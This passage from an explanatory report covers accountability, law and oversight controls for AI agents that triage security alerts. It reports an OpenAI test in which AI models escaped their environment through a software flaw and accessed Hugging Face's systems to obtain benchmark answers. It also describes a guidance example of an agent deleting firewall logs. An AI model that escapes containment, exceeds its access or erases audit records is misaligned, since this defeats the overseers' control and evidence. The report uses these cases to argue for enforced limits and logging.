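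The SOC also needs to keep planting attacks after approval. If it plants 25 a month, an AI whose recall had fallen to 80% would miss at least two in 97% of months, while an AI that still had 99% recall would do so in only about 3%. Two misses in a month are therefore a good reason to return the alerts to people, and even one is worth investigating.

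## Who answers for an automated decision, and what do rules require?

An organisation that lets AI close its alerts is still responsible for the attacks the AI misses. A contract can make a supplier share the cost but can't transfer responsibility to the software. Official guidance recommends that a named person be responsible for each AI system and that humans approve high-impact actions, though little of it binds private companies. The law doesn't settle when locking an account counts as an automated decision, or whether an AI's discovery of a breach starts a reporting deadline.

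### Tracing one wrong closure

Suppose the accountant has moved to her company's Dublin office, so EU law applies. The company pays an outside firm to monitor its systems, and that firm uses an AI agent from a software supplier. One night, a thief logs in from Brazil with her password, and the agent closes the alert. For three weeks, the thief copies customers' details from her mailbox and sends invoices with a new bank account number, until a customer phones to ask about the change.

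The analyst on duty never saw the alert, so they bear little responsibility. But another analyst may have taught the agent something wrong. Microsoft's agent stores feedback about emails with the name of the person who gave it. A similar record here might show that someone told the agent to treat Brazilian logins as normal.

The SOC manager has more to explain, because the manager allowed the agent to close this type of alert. If the agent had caught hundreds of planted attacks and passed its audits, that decision may have been a reasonable risk that turned out badly. If nobody had measured the agent's recall, the manager had no good basis for the decision.

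The accountant's company answers to its customers and to the data-protection regulator. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use the personal data in her mailbox. A controller must take security measures appropriate to the risk, so one missed attack doesn't prove that it broke the law. It must also choose suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees. The monitoring firm will usually be a "processor", which handles data on the controller's behalf and has its own security duties. Customers harmed by the breach can claim compensation from a processor only if it broke those duties or ignored the controller's lawful instructions.

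The software supplier's liability to the two companies depends mostly on its contracts and what it promised. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. It compensates individuals for harm such as injury or damaged property, so it would not repay the company for the diverted invoices.

| Party | What it controlled | What it should be able to show |
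|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Feedback to the agent and any approvals | What they saw before they acted |
| SOC manager | Which alerts the agent could close | Test results and audits of closures |
| Accountant's company | The choice of monitoring firm and the risk it accepted | Why its security suited that risk |
| Monitoring firm | The agent's daily operation | Logs, staffing and compliance with the contract |
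| Software supplier | The model and its updates | Which weaknesses and changes it disclosed |

A contract can settle much of this in advance, including who decides what the agent may close, who must announce a model update and who can see the logs after a breach. Contracts may often lack these terms. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports on a workshop with more than 400 participants, who stressed that AI incident responders need clear responsibilities across vendors and access to useful evidence.

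Responsibility is harder to trace when several AI agents contribute to one decision. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six security agencies in five countries, describes a wrong payment approved by a chain of planning, retrieval and execution agents. Each agent plays only a small part in the decision, and the scattered logs make it hard to find what failed. Triage systems that divide an investigation among several agents could have the same problem.

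### Controls that make responsibility workable

A named owner is useful only if that person can change or stop the system. In Microsoft's product, only someone with the Security Administrator role can pause the triage agent. An analyst without that role who notices overnight that the agent is closing alerts about real attacks can't pause it, so the SOC needs an administrator on call.

The agent also needs its own identity, so that people reading the logs can tell its actions from a person's. Microsoft recommends creating a new identity for the agent but lets customers connect an existing user account, whose permissions the agent inherits. If a SOC connected an analyst's everyday account, someone reading the logs could think the analyst had closed the accountant's alert.

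The agent should also have minimal permissions. Microsoft's agent for triaging reported emails needs four permissions to read data and one to manage alerts. These don't let it delete an email or lock an account, but they do let it close alerts, so the SOC has to limit which alerts it can close. Microsoft lets administrators switch individual alert types on or off.

The system around an agent should enforce such limits, so that they don't depend only on the agent following instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an OpenAI test in which AI models trying to solve a cybersecurity benchmark exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of the test environment, then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, to get the solution. OpenAI had deliberately left off its usual safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how a commercial triage agent would behave, but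 it does show why instructions alone are not enough.

The agent's work has to be recorded as it happens. According to the joint guidance, an agent can act differently even when given an identical prompt, so running it again after the breach may not reproduce the mistake. The record should include the alert as the agent received it, every search and its result, the version of the model and its instructions, and the final verdict. The agent's written explanation is not enough, because it can look sound even when the verdict is wrong.

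Records also need protection from the agent. In one of the joint guidance's examples, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it. They also warn that agents' logs can be large and repetitive, so organisations may be tempted to keep them only briefly. A breach can go unnoticed for months, so a SOC that keeps logs for only 90 days could lose the ones it needs.

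Reversing a wrong closure involves reopening the alert and checking the agent's other closures for the same mistake. If the agent closed 160 unusual-country alerts a day for three weeks, the SOC would have 3,360 closures to recheck, which would take 560 hours at 10 minutes each. Good records could greatly reduce that work, for example by letting the SOC start with the closures in which the agent never searched for forwarding rules.

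Switching the agent off would also send those 160 daily alerts back to people and take almost 27 hours of staff time a day, so the SOC needs a plan for who will do the work. It should also pause the agent before considering removal, because removing Microsoft's agent deletes all the feedback it has received, which could be the evidence that explains the mistake. The history of the incidents it triaged remains.

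### What official guidance asks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework that many organisations use to plan their security. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to AI, including AI used for defence. It says that a human should be responsible for an AI system's actions, and that organisations should assign responsibility for automated defensive actions such as blocking. It gives this its highest priority for defensive AI.

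The draft also gives top priority to triage of incident reports, where it calls for human review and validation. Its entry on triage doesn't specify whether a person must check every closure or only a sample, which is what a SOC most needs to know. Elsewhere, it recommends measuring precision, recall and how often people override the AI. Few SOCs track recall, so one that followed this advice would know more than most. The override rate is harder to interpret, because a low rate could mean that the AI is nearly always right or that nobody is checking.

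NIST has not finished the profile. Collins (2025) reported in *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment* that the agency planned a fuller public draft for 2026. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May, but in mid-November the project's page still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The page now calls the project NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, because the Trump administration refers to AI as "super intelligence". According to MeriTalk, NIST also plans to update its main incident response guide to cover AI.

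NIST's draft AI cybersecurity profile is voluntary, but it could still affect a company after a breach. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a legal commentary, suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could come to use the profile as a benchmark for reasonable security. The profile is still a preliminary draft, which makes it a weak benchmark.

On 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the release of joint guidance on AI agents in general, not only those that defend networks. Under the guidance, people should approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. It also advises organisations to classify actions by their likely impact and how easy they are to reverse.

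Closing an alert fits awkwardly into that scheme because people can easily reverse it but seldom do. The guidance also says that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, this would rule out an agent that reads employees' emails and dismisses possible attacks. But it also describes giving agents more autonomy in stages, and the Australian Signals Directorate's July statement advises starting with lower-risk uses before expanding. A SOC could reasonably treat the strict wording as advice about where to begin, but the agencies haven't said how it applies to alert triage.

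Australia has gone further for its own public service. In June, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which sets the government's technology standards, announced an addition to its AI standard that covers agents. Under this standard, agencies must assign a human to answer for an agent's decisions, even when the agent made them alone over several steps.

| Guidance | Status in late 2026 | Human oversight | Binding? |
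|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's profile | Preliminary draft, with comments under review | A responsible person for each AI system, and human review in triage | No |
| Joint guidance from CISA and allied agencies | Published in May 2026 | Approval before high-impact actions | No |
| Australian Signals Directorate's statement | Published in July 2026 | Approval points for riskier actions, and a way to halt agents | No |
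| Digital Transformation Agency's standard | Announced in June 2026 | A person accountable for the agent, and staff who can pause or stop it | Written as requirements for Australian government agencies |

### Could locking out an employee break the law?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Closing the accountant's alert probably doesn't count, because the decision is about the alert and affects her only indirectly. Locking her account is a decision about her, so whether it counts depends mainly on how much it affects her.

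An account lock that lasts until morning and causes an employee no loss is unlikely to be significant enough for the rules on automated decisions to apply. One that lasts for weeks, reduces her pay or leads to disciplinary action might be. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic. Those drivers lost their source of income, while an employee normally keeps her salary during a security check. It is unsettled how serious the effects of an ordinary security lock must be for the rules to apply.

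Even a significant automated decision can be lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Consent is a poor basis here because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. The GDPR's introductory text mentions the security and reliability of a service as a purpose for which a law could authorise such decisions, but it is unsettled whether a general legal duty to secure networks is specific enough to do so. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the accountant must be able to give her side, contest the lock and get a person to intervene, so in practice she needs a phone number that somebody answers.

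A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person has to approve it. European regulators say in their guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, which requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to an AI's verdict on a security alert if analysts almost always follow it, but the court was not considering security alerts.

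If the accountant had stayed in Manchester, British law would apply. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the rule there to allow most significant automated decisions, provided people can find out about them, contest them and ask for human intervention.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure such as an electricity grid. The Act's introductory text excludes components used only for cybersecurity from the safety component category, so an ordinary triage agent will usually fall outside it, even at a power company.

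A tool that watches employees for signs of theft or sabotage is a harder case, because the Act's high-risk list also includes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A system that scores each employee's trustworthiness could well count as high-risk, especially if managers use the scores in disciplinary decisions. A tool that only flags strange logins has a better case for exemption. An employer using a high-risk system would have to assign trained people with the authority to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses of this kind, so employers need to check which date applies.

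### When does the reporting clock start?

Laws on reporting breaches usually set a deadline that starts when an organisation learns of the breach or judges it serious. Lawmakers wrote these rules with human knowledge and judgement in mind.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Becoming aware of a breach of personal data |
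| NIS2, the EU's directive on network security for important sectors | 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller report | Becoming aware of a significant incident |
| US rules for listed companies | Four business days to tell investors | Deciding that the incident is material, without unreasonable delay |
| US health-privacy rules | 60 days at most to tell the people affected | The day someone knew, or would have known with reasonable diligence |

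European regulators interpret "aware" as having a reasonable degree of certainty that a breach has compromised personal data. Nobody had that certainty when the agent wrongly closed the accountant's alert, so her company's 72 hours would probably start after the customer's phone call, once a short investigation had confirmed the theft. The regulator could still ask whether the company should have been able to detect the breach sooner.

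The American health rules are stricter because they also apply to what an organisation would have known with reasonable diligence. Suppose a hospital's agent retrieved a record of a suspicious forwarding rule but closed the alert. The log could help show that a careful reviewer would have found the breach three weeks earlier. Keeping fewer logs would remove that evidence, but the hospital could not then show that it had been careful.

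The opposite case is also unsettled. Suppose an agent correctly concludes at 2:15 on Saturday morning that a thief has copied customers' data, but nobody reads its report until 9:00 on Monday. If the company became aware when the agent detected the breach, by then it has used almost 55 of its 72 hours under the GDPR and missed the 24-hour deadline under NIS2. If awareness requires a person, both periods start on Monday. A regulator might well reject that reading because it would reward companies for leaving reports unread, or might treat the unread report as a separate failure. A SOC can avoid the question by having the agent phone someone whenever it finds a likely breach.

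Outsourcing adds another delay. Under the regulators' guidelines, the accountant's company normally becomes aware when the monitoring firm informs it, and the firm must do so without undue delay. The contract should therefore state how quickly the firm will pass on its AI's findings, including at weekends.

An AI could also send the notification itself. Megas and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which notices may go out automatically and which need human review, for example because of their legal consequences. A wrong notice to a regulator or to thousands of customers would be hard to take back.

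### Does a human signature secure accountability?

People who must sign off on closing each alert may take more care because their names are on the decision, and an investigator will know whom to ask. But a signature shows only that someone had a chance to judge the alert.

Suppose an analyst has half an hour at the end of a shift to approve the agent's 160 closures. That leaves about 11 seconds for each, though triage usually takes minutes. If one closure hides a real attack, the analyst will probably miss it and take the blame for a decision they had no time to make. More time would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because analysts who can see a "harmless" verdict tend to accept it, as Bono's trial showed.

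Removing the signature can also leave nobody able to explain a decision, such as when an agent closes alerts under settings that nobody remembers choosing, with a model that the supplier has since replaced. But an automatic closure based on a fixed query and a saved result can be easier to explain than one an analyst made in a hurry, because anyone can rerun the query.

A SOC can make sign-off more meaningful by requiring fewer signatures. The manager could read the test results and the estimate of how many attacks the agent will miss, then sign the decision to let it close unusual-country alerts. The manager would sign again whenever the model changes. This would give analysts time to examine a sample of closures properly.

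When the customer phones about the accountant's invoices, that manager can explain why the agent was allowed to close the alert and what evidence supported the decision, while an analyst who approved it in 11 seconds could say only that it was on the list.
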